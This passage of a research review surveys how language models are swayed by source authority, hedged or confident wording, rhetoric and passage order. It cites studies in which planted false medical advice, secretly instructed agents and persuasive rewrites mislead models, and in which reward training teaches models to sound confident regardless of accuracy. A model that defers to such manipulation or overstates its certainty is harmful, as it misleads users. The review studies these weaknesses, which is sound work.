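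Two of these researchers had earlier found a direction that did generalise. Mammen and colleagues fitted it to correct answers written in expert and novice styles, none of which mentioned anyone's rank. Subtracting it made several models more accurate when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. The expert versions were formal and technical and the novice versions were casual, so the direction may partly represent formality. Whether a direction generalises seems to depend on the model, the questions and how researchers fit it.

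Joswin and colleagues also argue that authority erases the correct answer from the model's activations. They trained a simple classifier on activations from prompts without an endorsement to identify the letter of the correct answer. In Gemma 2, on questions where a physician's endorsement had changed the model's answer, the classifier's accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5% in the later layers. But the classifier detects only the letter. In one of their examples, the model worked out the correct changes in a patient's urine, then chose the physician's option, which contradicted them. At least in that case, the model kept the medical knowledge and changed only its choice, which is closer to the redirected attention that Sun and colleagues describe.

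### Removing a direction as a remedy

If one direction makes a model defer to misleading sources, removing it whenever the model runs might protect the model without retraining. Kumar and Chopra tried this with the authority direction, after subtracting the part that overlapped with the assistant direction. Agreement with wrong sources on trivia fell from 42.7% to 5.2% in Qwen3.5, but only from 59.9% to 44.0% in GPT-OSS and from 83.4% to 64.0% in OLMo-3.1. Some of the recovered answers were also unconvincing. For example, OLMo-3.1 still wrote that Barack Obama was born in 1959, but added "[answer] Born in 1961", which the scoring program counted as correct.

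When the source's claim appeared in a retrieved document, removing the source direction reduced wrong answers by 22 to 31 points across four models, compared with 57 to 70 points when the claim appeared in an inserted note. The document contained only a short attribution, so the test provides little evidence about longer passages.

Removing the authority direction did not measurably reduce general ability. Accuracy changed by between −4.0 and +0.5 points on 300 general-knowledge and reasoning questions and 200 arithmetic problems. With so few questions, the results are still compatible with losses of 6 to 14 points, depending on the model.

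Neither test includes sources that are right, so Kumar and Chopra did not test whether models still benefit from correct information after the removal. There is reason to expect that they would benefit less. The authority direction comes from correct endorsements as well as wrong ones, so removing it may also make the model ignore good corrections.

It may also overlap with a more general tendency to use whatever text is supplied. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derived a direction by comparing questions asked alone with questions preceded by a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Lyon." Steering along this direction shifted models between relying on their prior knowledge and relying on the supplied text. Steering towards the text also improved performance on tasks with retrieved documents, so steering away from it could make a model worse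 at using them.

The heads that respond to misleading arguments also respond to good evidence. Sun and colleagues gave models ambiguous stories, for which "cannot be determined" was the right answer, and fuller versions that settled the question. Copying the Llama head's output from the fuller version into the ambiguous one produced the answer supported by the evidence in 44.6% of cases. Disabling that head would therefore also interfere with justified changes to the model's answer.

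They instead trained a small correction to how these heads direct their attention. This raised accuracy by 12 to 41 points when models were given misleading arguments, and kept about 95% of the answers they gave without one. But every argument in that test supported a wrong option, so a correction that made models reject whatever the user recommended could have scored as well. In the web-page task, models kept only 68% to 82% of their original choices when no page contained an instruction.

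A better remedy would reduce unwarranted agreement without reducing warranted agreement. This may be possible, since Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that genuine and sycophantic agreement lie along different directions in a model's internal representations, and that each can be changed without affecting the other. No one has shown the same for justified and unjustified trust in sources.

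For some sources, much of the trust is deserved. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave an image-reading model the same news articles under different newspaper names. Its credibility ratings of eight outlets closely followed those of a professional rating service (a rank correlation of 0.88), though it overrated the Daily Mail. A trusted name tended to outweigh warning signs in the article. Steering reduced this tendency by 41%, and an instruction in the prompt reduced it further. Liao and Cao do not propose removing the model's trust in news outlets, because they consider most of it warranted.

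## Assertive and hedged wording

An author can make a claim sound more or less certain without naming any source. Most readers would give different weight to "Aspartame definitely causes cancer" and "Aspartame may cause cancer." Whether a language model should do the same depends on how the added word affects the sentence.

### Two things a hedge can do

Here are two hedged versions of the claim that aspartame causes cancer:

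> Aspartame may cause cancer.

> I think aspartame causes cancer.

If later research shows that aspartame is harmless, the author who wrote "I think" was wrong, because the phrase leaves the claim unchanged and only adds how firmly the author believes it. "May" would not make its author wrong, because it reduces the claim to a possibility that the evidence had not yet ruled out.

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) uses a similar distinction from linguistics. Approximators such as "somewhat" or "about" change the content of a statement, while plausibility shields such as "I think" lower the speaker's commitment to it. The distinction is not always clear in practice. For example, a toxicologist who is sure of a result might still write "may" because journals expect it.

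When hedged wording weakens a claim, a careful reader should always take that into account. "May cause" supports the answer "possibly", so a model that becomes only slightly more likely to answer "Yes" after reading it has interpreted the sentence correctly. "I think" should count against a claim only if writers who use it are wrong more often than writers who don't.

Hedging in answers written by language models is a weak sign of error. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. A hedge therefore justifies some extra doubt, but its absence is only weak evidence that an answer is right, since about three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Human authors may hedge for other reasons, such as politeness, so these rates may not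 hold for the pages they write.

The reader also has to judge how much doubt a hedge expresses. *Possible* is especially vague. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used or understood it to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that prior knowledge biased models' estimates of a speaker's certainty far more than it biased people's. A model that already believes aspartame is safe may therefore misjudge the certainty of an author who writes that it "probably" causes cancer.

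### Certainty that lowered accuracy

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto added 50 phrases expressing certainty, doubt or a source to trivia questions and let the model finish the sentence, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's...". They mainly tested GPT-3. On 53 questions about capital cities, accuracy was 14% with "We realize it's" and 100% with many other phrases. On a general trivia set, the model got 42% right after "I'm certain it's" and 56% right after "I would need to double check but maybe it's".

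Accuracy across four sets of questions averaged 47% with expressions of doubt and 40% with expressions of certainty. Verbs such as "realize" and "know", which presuppose that what follows is true, caused most of the gap. The gap was smaller in GPT-4, which scored 82.2% with hedges and 79.3% with phrases such as "I'm certain".

To explain this, Zhou and colleagues searched the Pile, a public text dataset used to train language models. In its pages from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions but only 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" were more common in answers (436) than in questions (222). People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people who know the solution often write "I think this should work" to be polite. A model that continues "I'm certain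 it's" may therefore be imitating someone who doesn't know the answer.

Percentages gave a similar result. The probability of the correct answer was lower after "100%" than after "90%" in 21 of 28 comparisons. The researchers read 100 uses of "100%" in the training text and found that 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty. This usage could plausibly explain the effect, but the evidence is limited to counts of phrases. The researchers did not train a model on text that uses these phrases differently to see whether the effect changed.

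The experiment also provides little evidence about whether hedged passages are convincing, because the added phrases only introduced the model's own answer and contained no answer for it to accept or reject. Zhou and colleagues also left out approximators, which are the clearest examples of hedges that change a claim.

### "Definitely" and "might"

Du and colleagues used their persuasion score to compare plain statements that contained an answer, such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz", with versions that added "definitely". They tested six sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The assertive versions tended to be more persuasive for yes-or-no questions but not for open ones. The effect was largest at 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Du and colleagues suggest that smaller models are worse at using a passage at all, and that larger ones are less influenced by it because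 they have stronger prior knowledge.

They also suspect that "definitely" may make "Yes" more likely, much as "not" may favour "No". The correct answer to all their yes-or-no questions was "Yes". Suppose a model reads that the capital of Slovenia is definitely Oz and is then asked whether it is Ljubljana. The sentence implies "No", but "definitely" would push the model towards "Yes". The persuasion score would still rise, because it ignores the direction of the change. This would also explain why the advantage did not extend to open questions, where the answer is a name.

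In 2026, Du returned to the question with a design that mostly avoids this problem. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,462 false statements and worded each in 19 ways, including "The capital of France might be London", "The capital of France is definitely London" and "My brother believes the capital of France is London". They analysed 16 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, using only facts that each model knew. A model counted as persuaded only if it denied that Paris was the capital and also agreed that London was. A model that answered "Yes" to everything after reading "definitely" would not count. Their measure is

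> context-following rate = persuaded / (persuaded + kept the true answer)

If a model follows 60 of 100 statements, keeps the true answer for 20 and contradicts itself on the other 20, the rate is 60/80 = 0.75.

Statements with "might" were significantly less persuasive than the average of the 19 wordings. Statements with "definitely" were not significantly more persuasive than average, although formal language, appeals to authority and commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were. "Definitely" could still have a small advantage over the plain statement, because the comparison is with the average wording.

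A sentence saying that London might be the capital of France gives little reason to answer that it is. A model that keeps its answer has therefore read the sentence correctly, and the result for "might" is not evidence of an unfair bias against hedges. The same reasoning applies to the brother's belief. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was among the more persuasive wordings even though it asserts nothing, probably because models took it as an instruction to answer on that assumption. The measure therefore partly reflects whether models follow instructions, as well as whether they believe the claim.

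In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models generally resisted the false statements better, and instruction-tuned models usually resisted better than their base versions. But in Gemma and the tuned Qwen models, the wording of the statements tended to make more difference as model size increased.

Confidence may also matter when models argue with each other. *CRAwDAD* (2025) had two reasoning models debate problems about cause and effect, and each was more likely to change its answer when its opponent was more confident. The more confident opponent may have had the better argument, so the debates don't show that the stated confidence caused the change.

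### Graders that penalise doubt

The clearest evidence that hedges make text less convincing comes from models that grade answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five models a question, a reference answer and an answer to grade, then added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to the answer. The graders could check the answer against the reference, so these phrases should not have affected their verdicts. The table shows how often each grader accepted GPT-4 answers that people had judged correct.

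| Grader | No added phrase | Confident phrase | Doubtful phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Confident phrases did not help with any grader. Doubtful phrases hurt with most graders, though GPT-4 Turbo was an exception and the larger Llama model was far less affected than the smaller one. GPT-4o accepted fewer wrong answers when they were hedged (11.4% instead of 17.9%), but its acceptance of correct answers fell much more, by 19 points.

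Some of the added phrases were strong enough that a grader could understandably reject the answer. One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which could be read as a refusal to commit. But such phrases had almost no effect on human graders, so the models were at least grading by a different standard.

These graders are now old, but the preference has persisted in newer reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to produce answers with high scores. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. They argue that a good reward model should rank answers in this order:

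> correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five models preferred wrong answers stated directly to the same wrong answers introduced with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", although the hedged versions should have ranked higher. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over the wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

Fein and colleagues then removed the direction in the models' activations that separated hedged from direct answers. Afterward, each reward model scored direct answers higher on questions where it had ranked the correct answer first, and hedged answers higher on the rest. The models therefore had some information about their own uncertainty, but a general bias against hedging had masked it.

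*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces this dislike to the people whose ratings train reward models, and warns that training on those ratings teaches language models to sound confident whether or not they are. That may help explain why so many wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* had no hedge. It would also make confident wording a worse guide to accuracy on pages models write.

Language models also penalize hedging when the content of an answer should matter more than its tone. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven models score job interview answers on a five-point scale. Answers with hedges such as "I think" and "perhaps" averaged 2.61, while answers with the same content but no hedges averaged 3.28.

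Graders do not penalise all noncommittal writing, though. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured vague statements more than people did. An answer can be vague without admitting doubt, so graders may penalise admissions of doubt but not imprecision.

Grading an answer is also different from deciding what to believe. An interviewer may reasonably want a candidate to sound sure, and a user may find a direct answer more helpful than a hedged one that is equally likely to be true. These reasons don't apply when a model is deciding which of two web pages about aspartame to believe. The grading results make it more likely that models are biased against hedged passages, but they don't measure that bias.

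### Does cautious science lose?

Tests on real web pages provide little evidence that confident wording makes passages more convincing. If it did, a careful research article could lose to a more confident blog post. Wan and colleagues' confident rewrites did not raise win rates, and Hagström and colleagues found hedges only weakly related to how much a passage influenced the model. Both studies used models that newer ones have replaced, and the recent tests that do find an effect used single sentences or answers to be graded.

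A model could have a legitimate reason to choose a confident passage over a cautious one. If one page says that aspartame may cause cancer and another says that it does not, only the second gives a definite answer. A model that must answer "Yes" or "No" could choose "No" for that reason, and not because the page sounds confident. To measure whether models penalize hedging unfairly, an experimenter would have to keep the claim the same and change only the author's commitment to it, for example by adding "we believe" to one of two opposing pages. The experimenter would also have to compare the result with how often authors who hedge this way are right. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out that confident language doesn't show that a claim is overstated. "Smoking causes lung cancer" needs no hedge, and a model that distrusted every firm statement would also make mistakes.

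Scientific writing may also reach the model in a less cautious form than its authors intended, because search systems often have access only to the abstract of a paywalled article. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used GPT-OSS 120B to rate, on a scale from 1 to 10, how strongly different sections of about 14,000 articles in eight journals stated the main result. In six of the journals, covering fields such as healthcare, chemistry and electronics, the ratings were lowest for the discussion section and higher for the abstract and conclusions. In the humanities and social science journals, the sections had similar ratings.

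A model that retrieves only the abstract may therefore get a bolder claim than one that reads the discussion. This could help the article compete with a confident blog post, but it could also leave out caveats the user needs. Thelwall's study covers one model and one publisher, and it measures how strong a claim appears, not whether the model accepts it. The model was also given the whole article when it rated each section, so the study does not show how it would treat an abstract alone.

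A model may accept a cautious passage but leave the caution out of its answer. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that many models' summaries stated findings more broadly than the original articles did, and that asking for a faithful summary made this worse. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect. If one of the other models accepted a page reporting that aspartame may raise the risk of cancer in some people, its answer could still omit the "may".

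## Rhetoric, emotion and professional style

Authors can also try to persuade by appealing to reason, emotion or authority, which Aristotle called logos, pathos and ethos. They can give an argument for the claim, try to make the reader afraid, hopeful or sympathetic, or rely on the standing of whoever supports the claim. Professional style can work without any of these appeals, by making a text read like a kind of document that people trust, such as a hospital note or an encyclopedia entry.

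The table illustrates each manner with the same false medical advice, that cold milk treats bleeding from the oesophagus (the tube from the throat to the stomach).

| Manner | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | Cold milk stops bleeding from the oesophagus. |
| Appeal to reason | Cold narrows blood vessels and milk coats the lining, so cold milk stops bleeding from the oesophagus. |
| Appeal to emotion | Dad was bringing up blood and we were terrified. Cold milk stopped it. Please don't let your family suffer like we did. |
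| Appeal to authority | A senior gastroenterologist confirms that cold milk stops bleeding from the oesophagus. |
| Professional style | Recommendations on discharge: cold milk, 200 ml by mouth once daily, to control oesophageal bleeding. |

A careful reader can examine the appeal to reason, because the argument fails if a coating of milk can't stop a bleed. The professional version adds a heading and a dose but no reason. If it convinces a model more than the plain statement does, the model is probably responding to the kind of document that version resembles.

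### False advice in hospital notes and forum posts

In February 2026 *The Lancet Digital Health* published a study in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave language models the advice about cold milk and many other medical falsehoods. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and several with extra medical training, on more than 3.4 million prompts. Most accounts of the article give these figures, but *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, mentions only nine models and over a million prompts.

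The falsehoods came in three kinds of text:

- discharge notes, which hospitals write when a patient leaves. Two physicians added one false recommendation to each of a set of real notes.
- Reddit posts. Physicians picked 140 health myths from more than 760 posts on two forums.
- vignettes, 300 short invented cases that physicians wrote and checked.

Each text appeared once with a neutral prompt and again with prompts built on ten fallacies, such as circular reasoning and appeals to emotion or popularity. The table combines the acceptance rates Dennstädt gives in *Medical False Statements* with the framing effects described in *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study.

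| Text | False claims accepted with a neutral prompt | Framings that raised acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge notes | 46.1% | authority, slippery slope |
| Reddit posts | 8.9% | none clearly |
| Vignettes | low | authority, and circular reasoning slightly |

Many of the other framings lowered acceptance in all three kinds of text. Across the study, models accepted 32% of the false claims with a neutral prompt. According to Science-Based Medicine, they accepted 35% when the prompt cited a senior doctor and 34% when it used a slippery-slope warning that ignoring the advice could have serious consequences. Telling the model that many people supported the statement cut acceptance to about one in eight.

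These overall figures mostly reflect discharge notes. If models accepted the vignettes about as rarely as the Reddit posts, the notes made up about 62% of the prompts ((32 − 8.9) / (46.1 − 8.9)). A framing that worked only in notes could therefore raise the overall rate.

Larger models generally accepted fewer of the false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%, and the small Gemma 3 4B over 60%. The medical models often did worse than general ones. One of them, MediPhi, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the best current models would accept the same claims.

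### What the models had to do

The rhetoric was in the prompt, not in the note or post. One neutral prompt quoted by Science-Based Medicine told the model to "indicate if it contains any medically incorrect information". The authority prompt said that a clinician with over 20 years of experience endorsed the recommendation, then asked, "Do you consider this statement medically correct?" A model that tends to answer "yes" would report an error under the neutral prompt and accept the false advice under the authority prompt, even if the clinician's endorsement had no effect.

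Comparing the framings with each other avoids this problem if they all ended with the same question. Acceptance was 35% with an expert's endorsement and about 12% with popular support. The expert's endorsement raised acceptance by only three percentage points over the neutral prompt, far less than the effect of Kumar and Chopra's note from a "verified source". Omar and colleagues' models had to inspect a claim for errors, which may have made them more careful than Kumar and Chopra's models, which had to answer a question.

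The models also had to say whether each text contained a logical fallacy. Every model spotted the fallacy in over 80% of the fallacious prompts, but they also flagged up to 62% of the neutral prompts as fallacious. A model that has just been asked to look for bad reasoning may treat "many people support this" as a reason to reject the claim, but a search assistant answering a question about cold milk doesn't normally receive that instruction.

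The study provides only indirect evidence about retrieval-augmented generation. The prompt contained the text, and the model did not have to choose between conflicting passages. Failing to flag a false line in a hospital note is also different from repeating it to a user as advice.

### Style or the claim itself?

Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, said in Mount Sinai's announcement that the wording of a claim matters more to these models than its truth. The 37-percentage-point gap between notes and Reddit posts can't establish this because the claims differed too. Science-Based Medicine describes the Reddit posts as the same claims in a casual style, but Omar and colleagues assembled the two collections separately.

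The Reddit myths included claims about mammography, putting garlic in the rectum, and foods that supposedly work as well as prescription blood thinners. The physicians had added false advice to the notes, such as avoiding citrus before laboratory tests or dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. A model has probably read many articles refuting myths about mammography and few or none about citrus and laboratory tests. The laxative advice also sounds less dangerous than the Reddit myths. Models might therefore have accepted the hospital falsehoods more often even if someone had posted them on Reddit.

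*Beyond Belief* (2026) found a similar difference between falsehoods that had circulated and falsehoods written for a test. Models rated genuine news more than two points higher for credibility than false claims from fact-checkers' archives. For newly generated falsehoods, the gap was less than one point in the two models tested on both. Deleting quotations, opening attributions and American politicians' names from the archived claims barely changed the result, so those cues don't explain why the models recognised the claims as false. But the collections also differed in format, source and how easy the claims were to verify, so the comparison shows only that some sets of falsehoods are much easier to recognise than others.

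To separate style from subject, Lai (2026) rewrote articles in a different style in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* The original articles were all true, with 1,421 about celebrities and 379 about subjects such as politics and crime. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called 17.5% of the celebrity articles fake, compared with 7.4% of the others. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such mistakes and showed no clear difference between the two groups.

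Lai then had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the celebrity articles as hard news while keeping their facts. If the gossipy style had led the models to call the articles fake, they should have done so less often with the new versions. DeepSeek called 10% of the articles fake both before and after, with three verdicts changing in each direction. GPT-5.2 called 22% fake before and 32% after. Perhaps a report on someone's private life looks odder in the style of political news, where readers expect named sources.

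The test was too small to rule out a modest effect of style. DeepSeek's verdicts were also unstable. When Lai reran the same prompt on the 249 celebrity articles that DeepSeek had labeled fake, 94 of the verdicts changed. A few changed verdicts among 50 rewritten articles could therefore easily be due to chance.

Changing the instructions helped DeepSeek more than changing the articles did. When Lai told it to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news, it corrected 77 of the 155 mistakes that it had just repeated with the ordinary prompt, though some of those verdicts might have changed anyway. It still caught about half of the fake celebrity articles, so the new role didn't make it more likely to accept fakes. The role hardly helped GPT-5.2, which corrected 3 of 33 mistakes and made 7 new ones. In a sample of the models' explanations that Lai read, the most common reason for rejecting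 a true article was that nobody could verify claims about private life. Many other explanations dismissed entertainment journalism as a genre, and changing an article's style would not remove either objection.

Professional style may still have some effect of its own. Formal language was more persuasive than average in Du and colleagues' test of single sentences, but Wan and colleagues' technical rewrites of whole web pages did not raise win rates. Neither test imitated a complete document such as a discharge note. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) came closer in its materials by having Llama 3 70B write each false claim in six styles, including a news report, a blog and an encyclopedia entry. Applying this method to the advice about cold milk would produce a hospital note and a forum post with the same error.

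### Emotional wording

In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) changed the emotional force of arguments while trying to keep their content. They started with 250 pairs of arguments in English and German. Each pair had one emotional and one plain argument for the same side of the same topic. GPT-4o wrote a calmer version of the emotional argument and a more emotional version of the plain one. Crowdworkers who compared a sample of rewrites with the originals rated their similarity in content 4.5 out of 5.

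Readers chose the more convincing argument in the original pair and in three altered pairs, or called the two equal. Suppose a reader prefers an emotional speech about refugees to a plain one, but prefers the plain speech once GPT-4o has calmed the emotional one down. Emotion had helped the speech, so the change counts as positive. If the calmer version instead overtakes a plain speech that the reader had preferred, emotion had hurt it, and the change counts as negative. For each set of arguments, the positive rate is

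> positive rate = average over original pairs of (number of positive changes among the three altered pairs) / 3

In Chen and Eger's study, emotion did not change between 54% and 62% of people's judgments. In parliamentary debates, it helped more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points. In arguments from an online debate portal, it helped and hurt about equally often, each in around 18% of cases. In a set of German arguments about health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that these topics call for more factual evidence. A dispute over aspartame is probably closer to these topics than to a parliamentary debate.

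Not every changed judgment was a response to emotion. The experiment had no rewrite that kept the emotional force the same, so it didn't measure how often rewording alone would change readers' minds. Readers also often disagreed, with all five readers of a pair giving the same answer at most 16% of the time. The difference between the positive and negative rates is more informative, because random changes should go in both directions.

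Eleven models from 2023 and 2024 behaved much like people on average. Their judgments stayed the same in about 48% to 68% of cases, and emotion helped more often than it hurt in every model except Qwen2.5 7B. But models and people often reacted to different arguments. Chen and Eger scored how well each model predicted the majority's preferences and the effect of emotion on them. The scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.49, where random guessing among three options gets roughly 0.33 and a perfect match gets 1. GPT-4o usually scored best. People disagreed so much that even a good model would have struggled to predict the majority.

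One of the three prompts included a sample answer that mentioned a logical fallacy. With that prompt, emotion made arguments less convincing more often than it made them more convincing to GPT-3.5 and the smallest Qwen model. This supports the suspicion that Omar and colleagues' models rejected rhetoric partly because they had to look for fallacies, but the other models in Chen and Eger's test didn't show the same reversal.

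Both arguments in each original pair supported the same conclusion, so a model could find one more convincing without changing its position. The experiment therefore measures which argument a model prefers, and doesn't show that a model would favor an emotional web page over a plain one with the opposite answer.

### Emotional appeals between agents

Models also read arguments written by other models. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one model made a final decision after reading the answers and reasons of five others, some of which had secret instructions to defend a wrong answer. In the tests of rhetoric, three of the five defended a wrong answer using logic, emotion or claims of expertise. The researchers compared the results with those from tests where the three had no assigned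 style.

None of these styles made the smaller deciding model, Qwen2.5 7B, easier to mislead, and it sometimes did slightly better. Qwen2.5 14B was more susceptible, and on difficult exam questions, logic and claimed expertise lowered its accuracy the most. Ko and colleagues also used short stories about people of different genders and races. When a story left out the information needed to answer, the right response was "unknown", and all three styles made the model up to 7 percentage points less likely to give it. When the story contained the answer, none of the styles had any further effect.

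The comparison probably understates the effect of rhetoric. Even the opponents without an assigned style were instructed to argue persuasively, and some of their prompts allowed them to fake authority or invent sources. Adding more rhetoric to arguments that already contained plenty might not change much.

One published case seems to show that models using emotional language can mislead the deciding model even when they are outnumbered. In the scenario, a woman and a man were consoling a friend after a break-up. The woman did most of the talking and listening, while the man stood by uncomfortably. Asked who had failed to respond with compassion, three models correctly named the man. Two others used emotional language to argue that it was the woman, and the deciding model chose their answer. Its stated reason was that they had offered a more nuanced view of compassion.

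This is weak evidence for the power of emotion, because it is a single example from the type of story where the main test found no added effect of rhetoric. Without an emotional style, two opponents still reduced the same model's accuracy from 83.4% to 65.1% on stories about gender that contained the answer, and three reduced it to 40.2%. In the main test, the number of models defending the wrong answer therefore mattered far more than their style. The deciding model also had instructions to base its answer on what the others had written, so some of its agreement came from following those instructions.

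### Rhetoric that models resist

The only two fallacious framings that raised acceptance in Omar and colleagues' study were an expert's endorsement and a warning about consequences, so models do not resist all rhetoric. Both resemble things that real doctors say. A discharge note might warn a patient that stopping a medicine suddenly could be dangerous, whereas "Many people support this" is much more typical of a forum. Models may have learned to accept kinds of persuasion that are common in reliable medical writing and to discount those that are rare in it.

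This would explain why an appeal to popularity reduced acceptance of a false claim even in a discharge note. The results for Reddit posts are less informative because models already rejected over 90% of the myths, so acceptance had little room to fall. An expert's support also may not be enough to make a model accept a claim it can already identify as false.

Outside that study, models resist forum-like rhetoric less consistently. In Ravikiran and Vohra's test, models gave up some correct exam answers when told that most people had chosen a wrong option. Chen and Eger found that emotional wording usually helped an argument more often than it hurt. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that persuasive rewriting makes automated fact-checkers less accurate.

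The task may explain part of the difference. Omar and colleagues asked models to find errors and fallacies, whereas the exam questions asked only for an answer. An experiment could test this by putting the advice about cold milk in a hospital note and in a forum post, and adding to each either a claim that the advice is popular or a senior doctor's endorsement. One group of models would check the text for mistakes, and another would read it and tell a patient what to drink. If the popularity claim lowered acceptance only in the first group, the models would be applying a rule for spotting fallacies when asked to, rather than resisting that kind of rhetoric in general.

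## Position, length and formatting

A search system can put a page first or last in the model's input, and the page's author can pad it with filler or break it into bullet points. These changes don't alter the evidence on the page, so a model is biased if they make it more likely to adopt the page's answer. Length is the hardest of the three to judge, because a longer page often contains more evidence.

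### Separating position from content

A model may rely mostly on the first passage because search systems usually put the best match there, rather than because of a position bias. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) estimated how much each passage contributed to an answer. The first passages contributed most when they were in ranked order. After shuffling, all positions contributed about equally, so the models were responding to the better content at the top of the ranking.

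Swapping the passages separates the two effects. Suppose a model reads the Medical News Today article, which supports "Yes", and the Reuters article, which supports "No":

| Order | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Medical News Today first | 0.65 |
| Reuters first | 0.45 |

Averaging the results from both orders gives 0.55, which balances out the effect of position. Half the difference, (0.65 − 0.45)/2 = 0.10, is the advantage of coming first. Testing only one order would have shown a clear win for whichever article came first.

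Averaging over both orders corrects the measurement, but the model's answer still depends on the order. A user sees the answer from only one order, so in this example they would get "Yes" or "No" depending on how the search system sorted the two articles.

Five passages can be arranged in 120 orders and ten in over 3.6 million, so experimenters try a random sample of orders, or move one passage and keep the rest in place. Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *RoToR*, changed the model instead. Their method sorts the passages by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, and adjusts the position numbers inside the model so that each passage is processed as if it came last. The original order then has no effect, and one run is enough. They also found that numbering the passages creates its own bias, so a swap that turns "Document 2" into "Document 1" changes both the passage's position and its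 number.

### One right passage among many

The best-known result on position comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). Models were given a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages that most closely matched the question without containing the answer. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the right passage came at the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle.

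Moving the passage that contained the answer could lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. With 20 or 30 passages, its lowest accuracy was below the 56.1% it achieved with no passages. It achieved 88.3% when given only the passage with the answer. A version of the model that accepted longer inputs did no better.

The effect is much smaller in recent large models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on eight models with 20 documents. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, but 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Even an unbiased model would show a small gap, because its scores at the five tested positions would vary by chance. The gaps were often larger in other languages. For example, DeepSeek-V4's was 2.7 points in English and 6.2 in Arabic.

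Some of the improvement since 2023 may come from an easier test, because Li and colleagues chose the other 19 documents at random, while Liu and colleagues chose passages that resembled the question. Reasoning also seems to help, since DeepSeek's models performed more evenly across positions when they reasoned at length before answering.

### Realistic search results

Real search results seldom consist of one right passage and several harmless ones. Some passages look relevant and lead the model to a wrong answer. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, measured this by telling a model to decline if a passage did not contain the answer:

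> distracting effect = 1 − P(the model declines | question, passage)

A passage without the answer counted as a hard distractor if its score was above 0.8. Over 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten results from embedding-based search.

In controlled tests with five passages, correct passages and hard distractors both had more effect at the beginning or end than in the middle. With only weak distractors around the correct passage, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 82.7% of questions correctly when that passage came last and 79.0% when it came second. With the correct passage first, moving a hard distractor from third place to last lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 72.9%.

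Cuconasu and colleagues then gave four models the top five passages from real searches in several orders. One order put the highest-ranked passages in the positions the model used best. None of the orders produced significantly different accuracy from random shuffling. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy was between 74.3% and 75.5% in every order.

They explain this by pointing out that hard distractors also rank near the top, so an order that puts right passages in the best positions puts distractors there too. Real results may also contain several right passages or none, so the position of any one matters less.

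But average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. If reordering the passages corrects 50 answers and makes 50 others wrong, accuracy stays the same. The result therefore shows that reordering is a poor way to improve a search system, but a user could still get a different answer when the order changes.

### Nearly full inputs

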